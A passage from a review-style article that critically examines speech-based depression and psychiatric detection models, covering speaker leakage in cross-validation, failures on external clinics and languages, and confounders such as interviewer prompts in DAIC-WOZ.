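Sensitivity rose by 18 points but accuracy by only two, because sensitivity is measured only on the depressed participants, who made up about 13 per cent of the total. A reader who looked only at accuracy would conclude that leakage hardly mattered, although J more than doubled.

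Sha and colleagues designed this to be a mild test. Everyone read the same words, and a person's own first half supplied at most one of the five votes, so it could change the result only when the other four were tied. A neural network trained on dozens of segments per person has much more opportunity to learn each person's voice.

Results from voice recordings in Parkinson's disease fall between these extremes. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used 195 recordings of 32 people and got an AUC of 0.892 when they split the data by recording and 0.780 when they split it by person. The two procedures also differed in how they weighted patients and controls, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. In a second dataset, with about 140 home recordings from each of 42 people with Parkinson's disease, they predicted severity and changed only the split. R² was 0.105 when they split by recording and −0.037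 when they split by person. An R² of 0 means the model does no better than giving everyone the average score, and a negative R² means it does worse.

### Leakage can make the model worse

Danylenko and Unold found that leakage can damage a model as well as make it look better than it is. Their 25 runs predicting PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ, described earlier, were half of a comparison between two ways of dividing data for cross-validation. They first set aside 20 per cent of the participants, about 38 people, as a test group that no model trained on, then divided the rest by person or by utterance. Dividing by utterance let the same people appear in both the training and validation data. The table gives the average results for models trained on sound.

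| | R², validation | Average error, validation | R², new people | Average error, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by person | −0.248 | 4.98 points | −0.058 | 5.00 points |
| Divided by utterance (leakage) | 0.256 | 3.60 points | −0.250 | 5.37 points |
| Giving everyone the training average | – | – | −0.100 | 5.15 points |

When information about the test speakers leaked into training, the models appeared to explain a quarter of the variation in depression scores. On new people, the same models did worse than models trained without leakage, and worse than predicting the same score for everyone.

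This probably happened because Danylenko and Unold stopped each run once the validation error no longer fell. With leakage, learning the voices of the people in the training data also reduced the validation error, so training went on for longer, and the extra learning was specific to those people. A team that uses a leaky validation set to decide when to stop will therefore choose a worse model and believe it is better.

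The effect depended on the type of data. Models that used only transcripts gained much less from leakage. Their validation R² rose from −0.236 to around zero, and their results on new people did not change. Words identify a speaker less well than the voice does. Models that combined sound and transcripts were in between. Their validation R² rose from −0.308 to 0.123, and their R² on new people fell from −0.147 to −0.224, though that fall was not statistically significant.

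Danylenko and Unold's conclusion that none of their models beat predicting the mean after they removed the leakage is slightly too harsh on the model trained on sound. That model had an R² of −0.058 and an error of 5.00 points, while predicting the training group's average for everyone gave an R² of −0.100 and an error of 5.15 points. An R² of zero would mean doing as well as predicting the test group's own average, which no one would know in advance. With about 38 test participants, however, a difference of 0.15 points on a 24-point scale is hardly evidence of a signal.

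### How many studies have the problem

The highest estimate of leakage, given earlier, comes from Sha and colleagues, who flagged 12 of the 25 studies in Liu and colleagues' review. The evidence is fairly direct for eight of the 12. Several put the same participants in both the training and test data, one had test data that were a subset of the training data, and one had published code that mixed speakers.

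The other four are inferences. One study cut its audio into 15-second pieces and "likely" spread them across the sets. In two others, training and validation errors fell together suspiciously closely. Leakage would cause this, but it can also happen when a model isn't overfitting. The last was listed because the paper is about identifying speakers, which does not show that its speakers overlapped.

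The values of J that Sha and colleagues list average 0.57 for the 12 studies flagged for leakage and 0.56 for the other 13. Five of the six highest values belong to flagged studies, but so does the lowest, −0.06. This comparison is a poor test of whether leakage raises scores, because the studies differ in their data, models and measures, and some of the 13 may have had leakage that their papers don't reveal. It does show that a reader cannot identify leakage from a high score alone, or rule it out because the score is modest.

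Danylenko and Unold found leakage in fewer studies, confirming it in at least six of 66 papers, though they could not check 16 more. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded 32 evaluations for splitting data by segment and kept 37. These counts don't give a leakage rate, because the review also excluded studies for other reasons, such as labels from questionnaires. Still, the mistake is common even by the lower estimates, and reviewers' quality checklists often miss it.

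The problem also occurs outside speech research. In 2017, Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and 28 of them (45 per cent) had split their data by recording rather than by person. The median error was 5.6 per cent in those studies and 13 per cent in the ones that split by person. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often, with medians of 9 and 10.5 citations.

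### When a model may know its patient

Some tools are meant to be trained on the person they assess. If a patient with recurrent depression sends a voice diary every week, a model could learn how that patient sounds when well and look for changes. Such a tool should not be tested only on new people. Saeb and colleagues write that the test people must be new for diagnosis, but that for following a known patient, the training data should contain that patient's earlier recordings and the test data the later ones.

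Max Little, who reviewed their paper, went further in the exchange published by Little and colleagues. He argued that each person's recordings often form their own cluster, so leaving a person out removes part of the pattern a model needs to learn. A poor score might then reflect inadequate training instead of the removal of an unfair advantage. This is a fair point about what the model could learn from more people, but it doesn't justify using a random split to evaluate diagnosis. New patients at a clinic aren't in the training data, so a model that fails on people it hasn't trained on will fail in the clinic.

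Saeb's team replied that a random split can make any fixed personal trait, such as nose length, appear diagnostic. They added that a random split is also wrong for monitoring, because the training data include recordings made after the moment the model is supposed to assess. The other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, agreed that the intended use should determine how the data are split. He advised against leaving out one person at a time, since such small test sets give unstable estimates, and recommended testing on 10 to 20 per cent of the data in each round.

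*Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression* compares these ways of splitting on the same data. It uses 710 phone recordings by 22 of the 30 hospital patients who enrolled in Wadle and colleagues' study. The patients were having sleep deprivation therapy, which can lift depression within days, so their mood changed a lot over a few weeks. They rated their depression from 0 to 3 with each recording. The researchers trained four types of model on 89 speech features. The table compares the lowest average error of the four with the error from predicting the same score every time.

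| How the recordings were split | Same patients in training and test? | Lowest error of the four models | Error with a constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups of patients | No | 0.455 | 0.499 |
| One patient left out at a time | No | 0.540 | 0.557 |
| Earlier and later halves of the study | Three of 22 | 0.439 | 0.491 |
| Alternate recordings of each patient | Yes | 0.380 | 0.482 |
| Random halves | Nearly always | 0.396 | 0.488 |

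In the first three rows, the models performed close to chance, and the researchers concluded that their methods could not predict the scores of unseen patients. With alternate recordings, the best model had an R² of 0.339, which the researchers took as support for models adapted to each patient.

The result is weaker evidence for monitoring than it appears. Differences between patients accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the depression ratings, and changes within patients for the other 53 per cent. A program that ignored the speech and simply returned each patient's average rating from the training half would have an R² of about 0.44, slightly below 0.47 because each average comes from only about 16 recordings. The best speech model did worse than this. Its success could therefore come entirely from partly recognising the speaker and predicting that patient's usual rating, without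 detecting any change in mood. In Wadle and colleagues' own analysis of these recordings, three speech features explained only 2 per cent of the variation.

Alternating recordings between the training and test sets also puts each test recording between two training recordings, one made a few hours before it and one a few hours after. A monitoring tool would only have the earlier one. The researchers also split the recordings into earlier and later halves, but they divided them by calendar date in a study that enrolled patients over more than three years. Most patients in the later half were new, so no split tested whether a model trained on a patient's earlier recordings could make predictions about that patient's later ones.

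Other research besides this study also supports personalised models. People differ greatly in how they normally speak, and comparing patients with themselves removes those differences. The study cites earlier work with 30 patients in which personalised models raised the correlation between predicted and actual mood from 0.61 to 0.79, and a larger project with more than 250 patients in which they were also better at distinguishing high from low severity. In bipolar disorder, one algorithm described earlier could recognise mania within a single patient but did poorly across several. Some of these gains could have the same explanation as the result above, if the researchers pooled all patients when calculating them and the models had learned each patient's usual level.

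A fair test would train the model on a patient's earlier recordings, predict the later ones, and compare its errors with those from always predicting the patient's average or last known score. The model would be useful only after the patient had supplied labelled recordings from both good and bad periods. DAIC-WOZ can't be used for this test because each participant has only one interview and one questionnaire score. Yeh and colleagues describe their overlapping condition as a simulation of repeated diagnosis, but a speaker's label never changes in their data, so copying the old label is always correct.

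## Do the models work on new populations, languages and recordings?

When researchers test a model on recordings that another team collected, its accuracy usually falls, sometimes to no better than guessing. A few simple features, mainly how fast and how loudly people speak, have shown the same association with depression in several countries. Few teams have tested models on another team's recordings or compared features across countries.

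### What a clean internal test leaves out

*Automatic analysis of speech representations to assess psychological distress* (Fernández-Velasco, Moreno-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful internal test on DAIC-WOZ with 125 participants, 60 of whom had symptoms of depression, PTSD or both. The researchers kept each person's data out of the training set whenever that person was in the test set, and chose their settings by nested cross-validation. Their best model, which used timing, intonation and loudness, had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for embeddings from a large pretrained network.

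The people in each test group were not in the training data, but they had volunteered for the same study, answered the same animated interviewer and filled in the same questionnaires as the people who were. The AUC of 0.65 therefore estimates how the model would do on further volunteers for that study. It is weak evidence of how the model would do on patients in another clinic, recorded with another microphone and diagnosed by a psychiatrist.

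Data preparation can further narrow the range of people a model is tested on. Fernández-Velasco and colleagues kept only answers longer than five seconds, because shorter ones give unstable measurements. This excluded five participants, all from the distressed group, who had no answer that long. A clinic would still have to assess patients who say very little.

In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) trained models on speech recorded at a clinic in Aachen and tested them on 20 patients and 19 healthy people at another German clinic, in Oldenburg. In an earlier study in Aachen, the team had separated 44 patients with major depression from 52 healthy people with an AUC of 0.93, using cross-validation. At both sites, participants spoke German and told one positive and one negative story from their own lives, prompted by a recorded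 voice on a tablet. Even so, the sites used different types of tablet, the Oldenburg participants were on average more than ten years older, and the Oldenburg patients were less depressed, with a mean score of 16 on the Beck Depression Inventory compared with 26 in Aachen.

| Information the model used | AUC in Oldenburg (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
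| Speech | 0.63 (0.52–0.75) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Speech, adjusted for age and education | 0.59 (0.43–0.74) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Age, sex and years of education | 0.67 (0.50–0.84) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Beck inventory | 0.82 (0.67–0.94) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Beck inventory and speech | 0.83 (0.67–0.95) | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The speech model flagged 19 of the 20 patients, but also 13 of the 19 healthy people. A model that used only age, sex and education did slightly better. Adding speech to the questionnaire hardly changed the AUC or J.

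The fall in AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 can't be attributed to the new clinic alone. The original figure came from a small sample and was probably too high. The team also trained a new model for the second study, a decision tree with 20 features, whereas the earlier model used ten features and a different algorithm. The tree's AUC equals the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which suggests that it gave almost only yes-or-no answers. A model with graded scores might have ranked people somewhat better. With 39 people, the true AUC could be anywhere from barely above chance to 0.75.

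Some features were higher in patients than in healthy people at one clinic and lower at the other. During the negative story, shimmer (irregular loudness) averaged 14.7 per cent in patients at both clinics, but in healthy people it averaged 12.7 per cent in Aachen and 16.9 per cent in Oldenburg. If the values follow bell curves, flagging anyone above 13.7 per cent, halfway between the Aachen averages, would flag 64 per cent of patients and 34 per cent of healthy people in Aachen, for a J of 0.30. In Oldenburg, the same cut-off would flag 65 per cent of patients and 95 per cent of healthy people, for a J of −0.30.

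Menne and colleagues attribute the reversal to recording conditions. That can't be the whole explanation, because a tablet that raised every reading would have raised the patients' readings too. The 19 healthy volunteers in Oldenburg may have been unusual by chance, which can easily happen in a group that small.

Menne and colleagues consider timing features more dependable, since patients in the combined sample paused for longer in total than other participants (47 seconds against 17 in the negative story). But the patients also told longer stories, averaging 81 seconds against 31. Pauses made up about 58 per cent of the patients' recordings and 56 per cent of the others', so most of the difference in total pause time comes from the length of the stories. In other studies, depressed people usually talk less. Some timing features also had opposite relationships with depression at different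 sites. In the negative story, longer stretches of uninterrupted speech went with higher depression scores in Aachen (correlation 0.43) and lower ones in Oldenburg (−0.23).

### How often researchers have tested on outside data

Two 2026 reviews found very different rates of external validation. Uy and colleagues found it in two of 68 studies (3 per cent), one that applied an existing model to a new population and one that tested timing features on an outside data set. Of the rest, 60 used only cross-validation or similar resampling, three held out part of their own data, and three had no predictive model. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found external validation in 12 of 37 evaluations (32 per cent).

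Muntean-Codrea and colleagues counted each data set in a study separately, but this explains very little of the gap. Their 37 evaluations come from 34 studies, so at most three come from a study already counted. At least nine of the 34 studies (26 per cent) must have had an external test.

The choice of studies matters more. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues used strict entry rules that excluded much of the weaker work. They also searched IEEE Xplore, an engineering database that Uy and colleagues did not search. Engineers often train a model on one public collection and test it on another, and nine of the 12 external tests were done this way. Uy and colleagues covered a wider range of mental health outcomes and included studies that only looked for associations. Only about six studies appear in both reviews.

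The other three of the 12 tests applied a model fixed in advance to a new group of patients recruited for the purpose. Counting only those three gives 8 per cent, much closer to Uy and colleagues' figure. These lower figures are the better measure of how often anyone has tried a depression model on new patients. The 32 per cent figure includes tests on any second collection and applies only to the better-designed studies.

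### Published models on other teams' recordings

Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt two published depression models that had scored about 0.95 on their own data, and tested them on other teams' data. The original researchers had tested both models only on new speakers, so speaker leakage does not explain the high scores. Ishikawa and Duke did not adjust either model to the new data, kept the original threshold, and combined each person's results into one decision.

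The first model uses transcripts of Chinese interviews from the CMDC collection. A pretrained Chinese language network turns each question and answer into an embedding, from which a simple classifier estimates the probability of depression. The person's score is the average probability over all the questions. Two of the outside collections, MODMA and PDCH, are also Chinese. PDCH consists of consultations with Hamilton scores, which have three possible cut-offs for depression.

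The last column of the table, calculated from the AUC, gives the highest J that any threshold could achieve if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

| Tested on | Language | People | Macro-F1 | AUC | Best possible J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC, cross-validated | Chinese | 78 | 0.95 (F1) | 0.980 | 0.85 |
| MODMA | Chinese | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 | 0.25 |
| PDCH, Hamilton score of 8 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 | 0.09 |
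| PDCH, 17 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 | 0 |
| PDCH, 24 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 | 0 |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 | 0.11 |
| ANDROIDS | Italian | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 | 0 |

A model can fail on new data in two ways. It may rank people badly, so that ill people score no higher than others. Or it may rank them reasonably well but on a shifted scale, so that the old threshold gives everyone the same classification. The AUC reflects only the first problem because it does not depend on a threshold, while macro-F1 is sensitive to both.

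The Chinese model had both problems. On E-DAIC, its macro-F1 is the same as if it had labelled all 275 people depressed, when only 86 were. On PDCH, its scores are the same as if it had labelled everyone "not depressed", so its macro-F1 rises with the cut-off even as its AUC falls.

On MODMA, the macro-F1 of 0.265 is again what a model would score by giving everyone the same label. The AUC of 0.672 suggests that the model ranked people better than chance, so a new threshold might improve the macro-F1, though only modestly. With 36 people, however, the AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.85. On the other collections the ranking was close to chance, so a new threshold would barely help.

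PDCH is a hard test because the model was trained to tell patients from healthy people, but 53 of the 62 people in PDCH are depressed by the lowest cut-off. At the higher cut-offs, the model therefore has to tell severe depression from milder depression. This makes weak results understandable, but a clinic would also need to make such distinctions.

The second model was trained on ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian interviews. It combines an analysis of sound with an analysis of words by a language network pretrained on Italian. On ANDROIDS, it had a macro-F1 of 0.955.

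| Tested on | People | Macro-F1, combined | AUC, combined | Macro-F1, sound | AUC, sound | AUC, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC (Chinese) | 78 | 0.400 | 0.630 | 0.647 | 0.768 | 0.288 |
| MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.425 | 0.390 | 0.482 | 0.378 |
| PDCH (Chinese) | 62 | 0.503 | 0.520 | 0.472 | 0.625 | 0.468 |
| E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.524 | 0.250 | 0.518 | 0.553 |

Language is a serious complication here because none of the outside collections is in Italian. An Italian-language network would not be expected to work on Chinese transcripts, and Ishikawa and Duke warn against concluding from this that word-based models cannot transfer. The first model's failure on MODMA and PDCH is more informative because the language did not change.

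The sound model did transfer to CMDC, where its AUC of 0.768 was the best outside result of either model. A good threshold could turn that into a J of about 0.4. But the same model had an AUC of only 0.482 on MODMA. Both collections are Chinese, so language cannot explain the difference. They differ in interview style, recording equipment, patients and the definition of depression, and one test on each is not enough to tell which of these mattered.

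### When a new threshold is enough

A shifted scale is the easier problem to fix. Ishikawa and Duke also had a general-purpose language model, gpt-oss-120b, estimate each person's probability of depression from the E-DAIC transcripts, without training it on the E-DAIC labels. It ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.825, better than any of the transferred models above, but its probabilities were too low. The best threshold was about 0.15, and it stayed between 0.13 and 0.17 whichever participant they left out. With the threshold chosen this way, the model correctly classified 58 of the 86 depressed people and 138 of the 189 others, for a J of 0.40.

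This is some of the better evidence that a model can work on people it was not built for, at least when it is given transcripts of what they said. Ishikawa and Duke could not check all of the language model's training data, but it is unlikely to have included the E-DAIC recordings because access to them is restricted. The transcripts also covered the whole interview, including its questions about mental health. Choosing the threshold still required questionnaire scores from 274 people in the same study.

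Questionnaires have the same weakness. In the two German clinics, the model using the Beck inventory learned its threshold from Aachen patients, who were more severely ill than those in Oldenburg. When applied in Oldenburg, it correctly classified every healthy person but missed nine of the 20 patients. Its AUC of 0.82 was still good, so a lower threshold would have detected more patients.

### Changing the language

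*Vocal markers of schizophrenia* (Parola, Rybner and colleagues, 2023), a conference abstract, tested whether models that recognise schizophrenia from the voice also work in other languages. It used more than 4,000 recordings of 231 patients and 238 matched controls who spoke Danish, German, Mandarin or Japanese. The models had F1 scores of 70 to 80 per cent on new speakers of the training language, but performed close to chance on languages they had not been trained on.

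The study also tested two ways of using several languages at once. One trained a single model on the pooled languages. The other, a mixture of experts, trained a separate model on each language and combined their predictions in a weighted sum. Both raised F1 to only 55 to 60 per cent. The abstract does not specify whether this is the F1 for the patient group. If it is, labelling everyone a patient would have scored higher, at 66 per cent. The recordings in different languages presumably also came from different hospitals, so part of the failure may be due to differences in equipment or diagnostic habits.

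Earlier work had predicted depression severity across German, Hungarian and Italian, but *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) describes models failing to transfer between tonal languages, such as Mandarin, and non-tonal ones, such as English. The proposed reason is that pitch distinguishes words in tonal languages. In Mandarin, "ma" means "mother" when the pitch is high and level, and "horse" when it dips. Speakers cannot flatten their pitch much without changing the words, so a model that learned from English speakers to associate flat pitch with depression may have little signal to use. This explanation is plausible, but the Italian sound model did well on one Chinese collection and poorly on another, so the tonal divide is not the only obstacle.

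*Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression* reports a more hopeful result for Vietnamese, which is tonal, and Japanese, which is not. The researchers found 12 features that behaved consistently in both data sets. Most describe the shape of the sound's frequency spectrum, and pitch statistics play little part. Restricting the model to these shared features did not reduce its performance for the Vietnamese speakers, with an AUC of 0.913 against 0.911 for a model built for that country alone. But the researchers used both data sets to choose the features, so neither country was new. A test on a third language would show whether the 12 features work more widely.

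*Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) changed both the language and the patients, using English recordings from the general population and German recordings of people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that can itself affect speech. Balanced accuracy was 66 per cent, equivalent to a J of 0.32. The study rescaled every feature separately within each data set, which may have helped because it removes any constant difference between microphones or languages. A clinic could do the same without knowing any diagnoses, once it had recordings from enough local patients. Rescaling cannot fix a feature if the difference between patients and healthy people changes direction, as it did for shimmer in the German clinics.

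The most favourable cross-dataset scores come from *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025), which combined sound and text. Models trained on English collections mostly exceeded 70 to 80 per cent weighted F1, an average that gives the larger class more influence. Models trained on MODMA transferred poorly to every other collection, which the study attributes to MODMA's small size and unusual tasks. The English results are hard to apply to psychiatry because two of the three English collections the study names, ADReSS and PITT, concern Alzheimer's disease, and only DAIC-WOZ concerns depression. The ADReSS recordings also come from the Pitt collection, so a model trained on one and tested on the other may be tested on speakers it has already heard.

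Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed 37 evaluations and found only one genuine test across both data sets and languages. Performance dropped substantially in that test.

### A large and varied American sample

Sha and colleagues looked for a signal of depression or anxiety by training and testing new models within a large collection with varied recording conditions. They did not test any published model on new data. The collection, Bridge2AI, has 833 participants from five specialty clinics in North America, which used different recording devices. About 770 participants filled in questionnaires for depression and anxiety. At the usual cut-offs, 100 people counted as depressed and 86 as anxious.

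They started with 11 acoustic features that had looked promising in earlier research. The strongest correlation with depression was −0.08, for speaking rate, meaning depressed people spoke slightly more slowly. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome look small when one group is much larger than the other. This one converts to an AUC of about 0.57, which is weak but in the expected direction.

The table shows Youden's J for four types of model, averaged over many random divisions of the speakers, with the standard deviation across divisions in brackets. The first three used the 11 features, and the fourth, a small neural network, processed the changing sound spectrum of a passage that everyone read aloud.

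| Model | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.08 (0.10) | 0.01 (0.11) |
| Random forest | 0.01 (0.06) | 0.05 (0.09) |
| Support vector machine | 0.02 (0.10) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| Neural network | 0.00 (0.08) | 0.03 (0.06) |

The random forest was 78 per cent accurate for depression, lower than the 87 per cent that labelling everyone "not depressed" would achieve. Results from a story-recall task were essentially the same as those from reading.

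Sha and colleagues found no reliable evidence that mental disorders can be detected from audio, and their data support this well for the methods they tried. With 100 depressed people, the margin of error on the logistic regression's J is about 0.1 either way, so its J in this study could not be close to the 0.67 that reviewers calculated from published results.

The conclusion is narrower than it seems because the methods were limited. The 11 features did not include pauses and loudness, two of the features with the best support in the literature. Sha and colleagues did no tuning, and they could not run pretrained speech networks because the raw audio was unavailable. The speech came only from reading and retelling a story, not from free conversation, and reading tends to bring out smaller differences. The labels came from questionnaires.

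The comparison group also made the task harder than usual. Participants qualified for Bridge2AI because of neurological, mood or voice disorders, among other conditions. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, which analysed the same version of the data, reported 148 people in the control group, 106 with Parkinson's disease and 73 with dementia. Most of the "not depressed" people were therefore patients, and many had illnesses that change the voice. A model would have to distinguish depression from these other causes of slow or unsteady speech. That is closer to what a hospital would need than separating patients from healthy volunteers, and it may explain part of the gap between these results and the published ones.

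Bridge2AI is public, so other teams could try stronger models on it. It includes detailed spectrograms, which show how the energy at each frequency changes over time, and the output of a pretrained speech network. Sha and colleagues' analysis appears to be the only published psychiatric result from this dataset.

### Findings that have held up

The best replication is of speech features rather than a finished model. Uy and colleagues report that slower and quieter speech went with more severe depression across languages and countries, in remotely collected recordings from English, Spanish and Dutch cohorts. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* identifies speaking rate as the robust marker.

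The recordings appear to come from RADAR-MDD, a study with sites in London, Barcelona and the Netherlands. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* describes part of its procedure, in which participants talked about something they were looking forward to in the next seven days and filled in the PHQ-8. Because all three countries used the same procedure, the language and population vary while most other things stay the same. Ishikawa and Duke's collections differ in many ways at once, which makes their failures harder to interpret.

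The replication covers only three non-tonal European languages and self-reported severity. It shows that a speech feature is related to severity across many people, but not how accurate a test would be for one person. In the Bridge2AI result, speaking rate pointed in the same direction, with an AUC of about 0.57. Together, these results suggest a real but small effect.

In a randomised trial, Uy and colleagues reported that measures of pausing and timing tracked patients' response to treatment over time.

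The strongest candidates among complete models come from the three studies that Muntean-Codrea and colleagues rated as highly ready for clinical use. The first, described earlier, used smartphone recordings of older adults. The second tested a depression model on two independent sets of recordings, both made under a plan set in advance. The third screened children and adolescents for bipolar disorder and major depression using features that clinicians can interpret. It supplied two of the four highly rated evaluations.

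These studies show that models can be tested externally on clinically assessed patients, even with ordinary phones and in age groups that most datasets leave out. But the readiness rating by itself is not evidence that the models kept their accuracy, because an externally tested model gets the same rating whether it did well or badly.

Large cohorts reduce the risk that high scores come from luck in small samples. CONVERGE has nearly 8,000 speakers, all Chinese-speaking women, whose diagnoses came from a structured interview. Uy and colleagues also describe a study of a large Mandarin-speaking cohort that reported 94.8 per cent accuracy. It combined measures of voice quality with i-vectors, compact numerical summaries of a voice first developed for speaker recognition. Because the cohort was large, that score is unlikely to be due to chance in choosing the test speakers.

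Even in a large cohort, a test is not external if the test speakers come from the same collection as the training speakers. CONVERGE includes only women, so a model cannot score well by recognising a speaker's sex, as it might in DAIC-WOZ, where a higher proportion of women than men are depressed. However, results from CONVERGE cannot show whether a model would work for men.

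## Are the models detecting illness or something that accompanies it?

Testing only on new speakers rules out speaker leakage, but a model can still classify those speakers correctly by detecting a confounder instead of the illness. A confounder is anything else that differs between the ill and healthy groups and also affects the recordings.

Sex is the simplest example. Suppose a dataset has 100 depressed people, 75 of them women, and 100 people without depression, 40 of them women. A model that has only learned to distinguish women's voices from men's, and flags every woman, has a sensitivity of 75 per cent and a specificity of 60 per cent, for a Youden's J of 0.35. It would do about as well on new speakers from the same source. Scoring the sexes separately makes the fault obvious, because the model flags all 115 women and none of the 85 men, so J is 0 in both groups.

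DAIC-WOZ has a milder version of this imbalance, and Bailey and Plumbley warned in 2021 that it had led to inflated results. Researchers usually know each speaker's sex, so they can correct for it fairly easily, but other confounders are harder to notice.

### Clues in the interviewer's questions

The hidden operator of Ellie, the interviewer in DAIC-WOZ, could choose among 191 prompts to follow up on a participant's answers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could use those choices to detect depression. They compared a Longformer, a pretrained language network that can process long documents, with a graph network, which links each interview to the words it contains. They trained each kind of model on 107 transcripts, once using only the participants' words and once using only Ellie's, and tested it on 35 others, 12 of them from depressed people.

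The counts in the table are worked back from the published F1 scores.

| Model | Words it used | Depressed people identified (of 12) | Others cleared (of 23) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant's | 8 | 18 | 0.72 |
| Longformer | Ellie's | 10 | 20 | 0.84 |
| Graph network | Participant's | 11 | 19 | 0.85 |
| Graph network | Ellie's | 11 | 20 | 0.88 |
| Graph network | Both, flagging only if the two versions agreed | 10 | 22 | 0.90 |

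Models given only Ellie's words did at least as well as models given only the participants' words. For the graph network, the advantage of using Ellie's words amounts to one participant.

Burdisso and colleagues found that the graph network trained on participants' words drew on the whole conversation, while the one trained on Ellie's words relied mainly on a short stretch after the midpoint, when she asked about past mental health problems. A Longformer trained on Ellie's words from only the second half of each interview scored 0.84, the same as with whole interviews, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

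In one interview, the graph network based its decision on just four questions, including whether the participant still went to therapy. Ellie could ask anyone whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, but asked these follow-ups only if they said yes. The model was therefore using the participant's own account of their history, revealed by the interviewer's next question. That history is different from current depression. This participant's troubles had started at about age ten, and they had not been to therapy since their teens.

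The 35 test interviews were DAIC-WOZ's validation set, which researchers also use to tune models. *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, added the official test set and the Italian ANDROIDS interviews, in which 64 of the 116 speakers had a psychiatrist's diagnosis of depression. The table shows macro-F1 scores.

| Model | Words it used | ANDROIDS, cross-validated | DAIC-WOZ, validation set | DAIC-WOZ, test set |
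|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant's | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer | Interviewer's | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Graph network | Participant's | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graph network | Interviewer's | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer did much worse with the interviewer's words than with the participants', while the graph network did slightly better. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would score 0.41, so neither interviewer-only model did very well. The Longformer's validation score with the interviewer's words was also 0.73 this time, down from 0.84 in 2024. On E-DAIC's test set, however, it scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participants'. There is good evidence that the interviewer's prompts reveal something about depression, but only weak evidence that they reveal more than the participants' answers.

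The ANDROIDS result is the most striking, because the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. The graph network relied on prompts about family, work and the past week. The patients came from mental health centres, so the interviewers may have known who was ill and spoken to them differently. Some of the "interviewer" signal could also come from the participants' pauses, because the team treated every gap between a participant's utterances as the interviewer's turn and transcribed it with software. One E-DAIC transcript has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!", a phrase that speech recognisers sometimes produce from silence.

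Danylenko and Unold found that 28 of the 66 DAIC-WOZ papers they reviewed (42.4 per cent) used the interviewer's turns as input. Another 17 did not make this clear, so the true share could be as high as 68 per cent. Among the five papers with adequate documentation, the models with the lowest errors all used the interviewer's prompts. The experiments above concern transcripts, but Danylenko and Unold think audio models could have the same problem if the interviewer's voice is left in the recording.

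Deleting the interviewer's turns removes only some of the clues to a diagnosis, because a participant who answers "yes, it's very useful" to a question about therapy still reveals having had therapy.

### Talking about symptoms

Models that read transcripts can also use what people say about their symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke asked the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, estimate each E-DAIC participant's answers to the eight PHQ-8 questions, add them up, and give a probability of depression. It ranked the participants with an AUC of 0.825, without training on the dataset's labels. A model that they trained on the transcripts reached only 0.647 on people outside its training data.

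Training on a few hundred interviews was evidently less useful than general knowledge of how people describe depression. The comparison is not quite even, because the trained model used only the participants' side of the conversation, while gpt-oss-120b read both sides. Ishikawa and Duke argue that gpt-oss-120b could not have learned the interviewer's habits, since it never trained on the dataset. That rules out the shortcut that Burdisso and colleagues found, but the model could still infer things about participants from the interviewer's questions. For example, a question about whether a person still goes to therapy implies that the person has been in therapy.

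As described earlier, Ishikawa and Duke compared symptom-heavy and symptom-light passages to measure how much a model's estimate depends on the topic. A smaller language model rated each passage from 0 (no sign of depression) to 3 (strong, direct talk about the speaker's own symptoms), and each participant had to supply at least ten seconds of speech of each kind. Both kinds came from the same person on the same day, so the person's health could not explain any difference between the estimates.

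The text model's estimated probability of depression rose by 0.42 in the symptom-heavy passages, while the audio model's hardly changed. Ishikawa and Duke found the same pattern with each of five random seeds. Among the 132 participants with usable data for both models, the gap between the two models was 0.41, though its exact size depends on automatic ratings that no clinician checked.

The audio result is harder to interpret. If depression changes a person's voice throughout a conversation, a good audio model should give similar scores whatever the topic. But a model that detects nothing would do the same, and the speech models tested on E-DAIC have generally been weak.

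A model can reasonably rely on what people say about their symptoms. Clinicians do the same, and Ishikawa and Duke point out that direct discussion of mood, sleep, appetite or suicidal thoughts is clinically meaningful. A tool meant to conduct or summarise that kind of interview should use the answers. However, the labels in E-DAIC come from a questionnaire about symptoms, so a text model is largely predicting one self-report from another. To be useful, such a tool would have to be better or more convenient than eight written questions. It would also miss people who hide their symptoms, a problem researchers hoped speech would solve.

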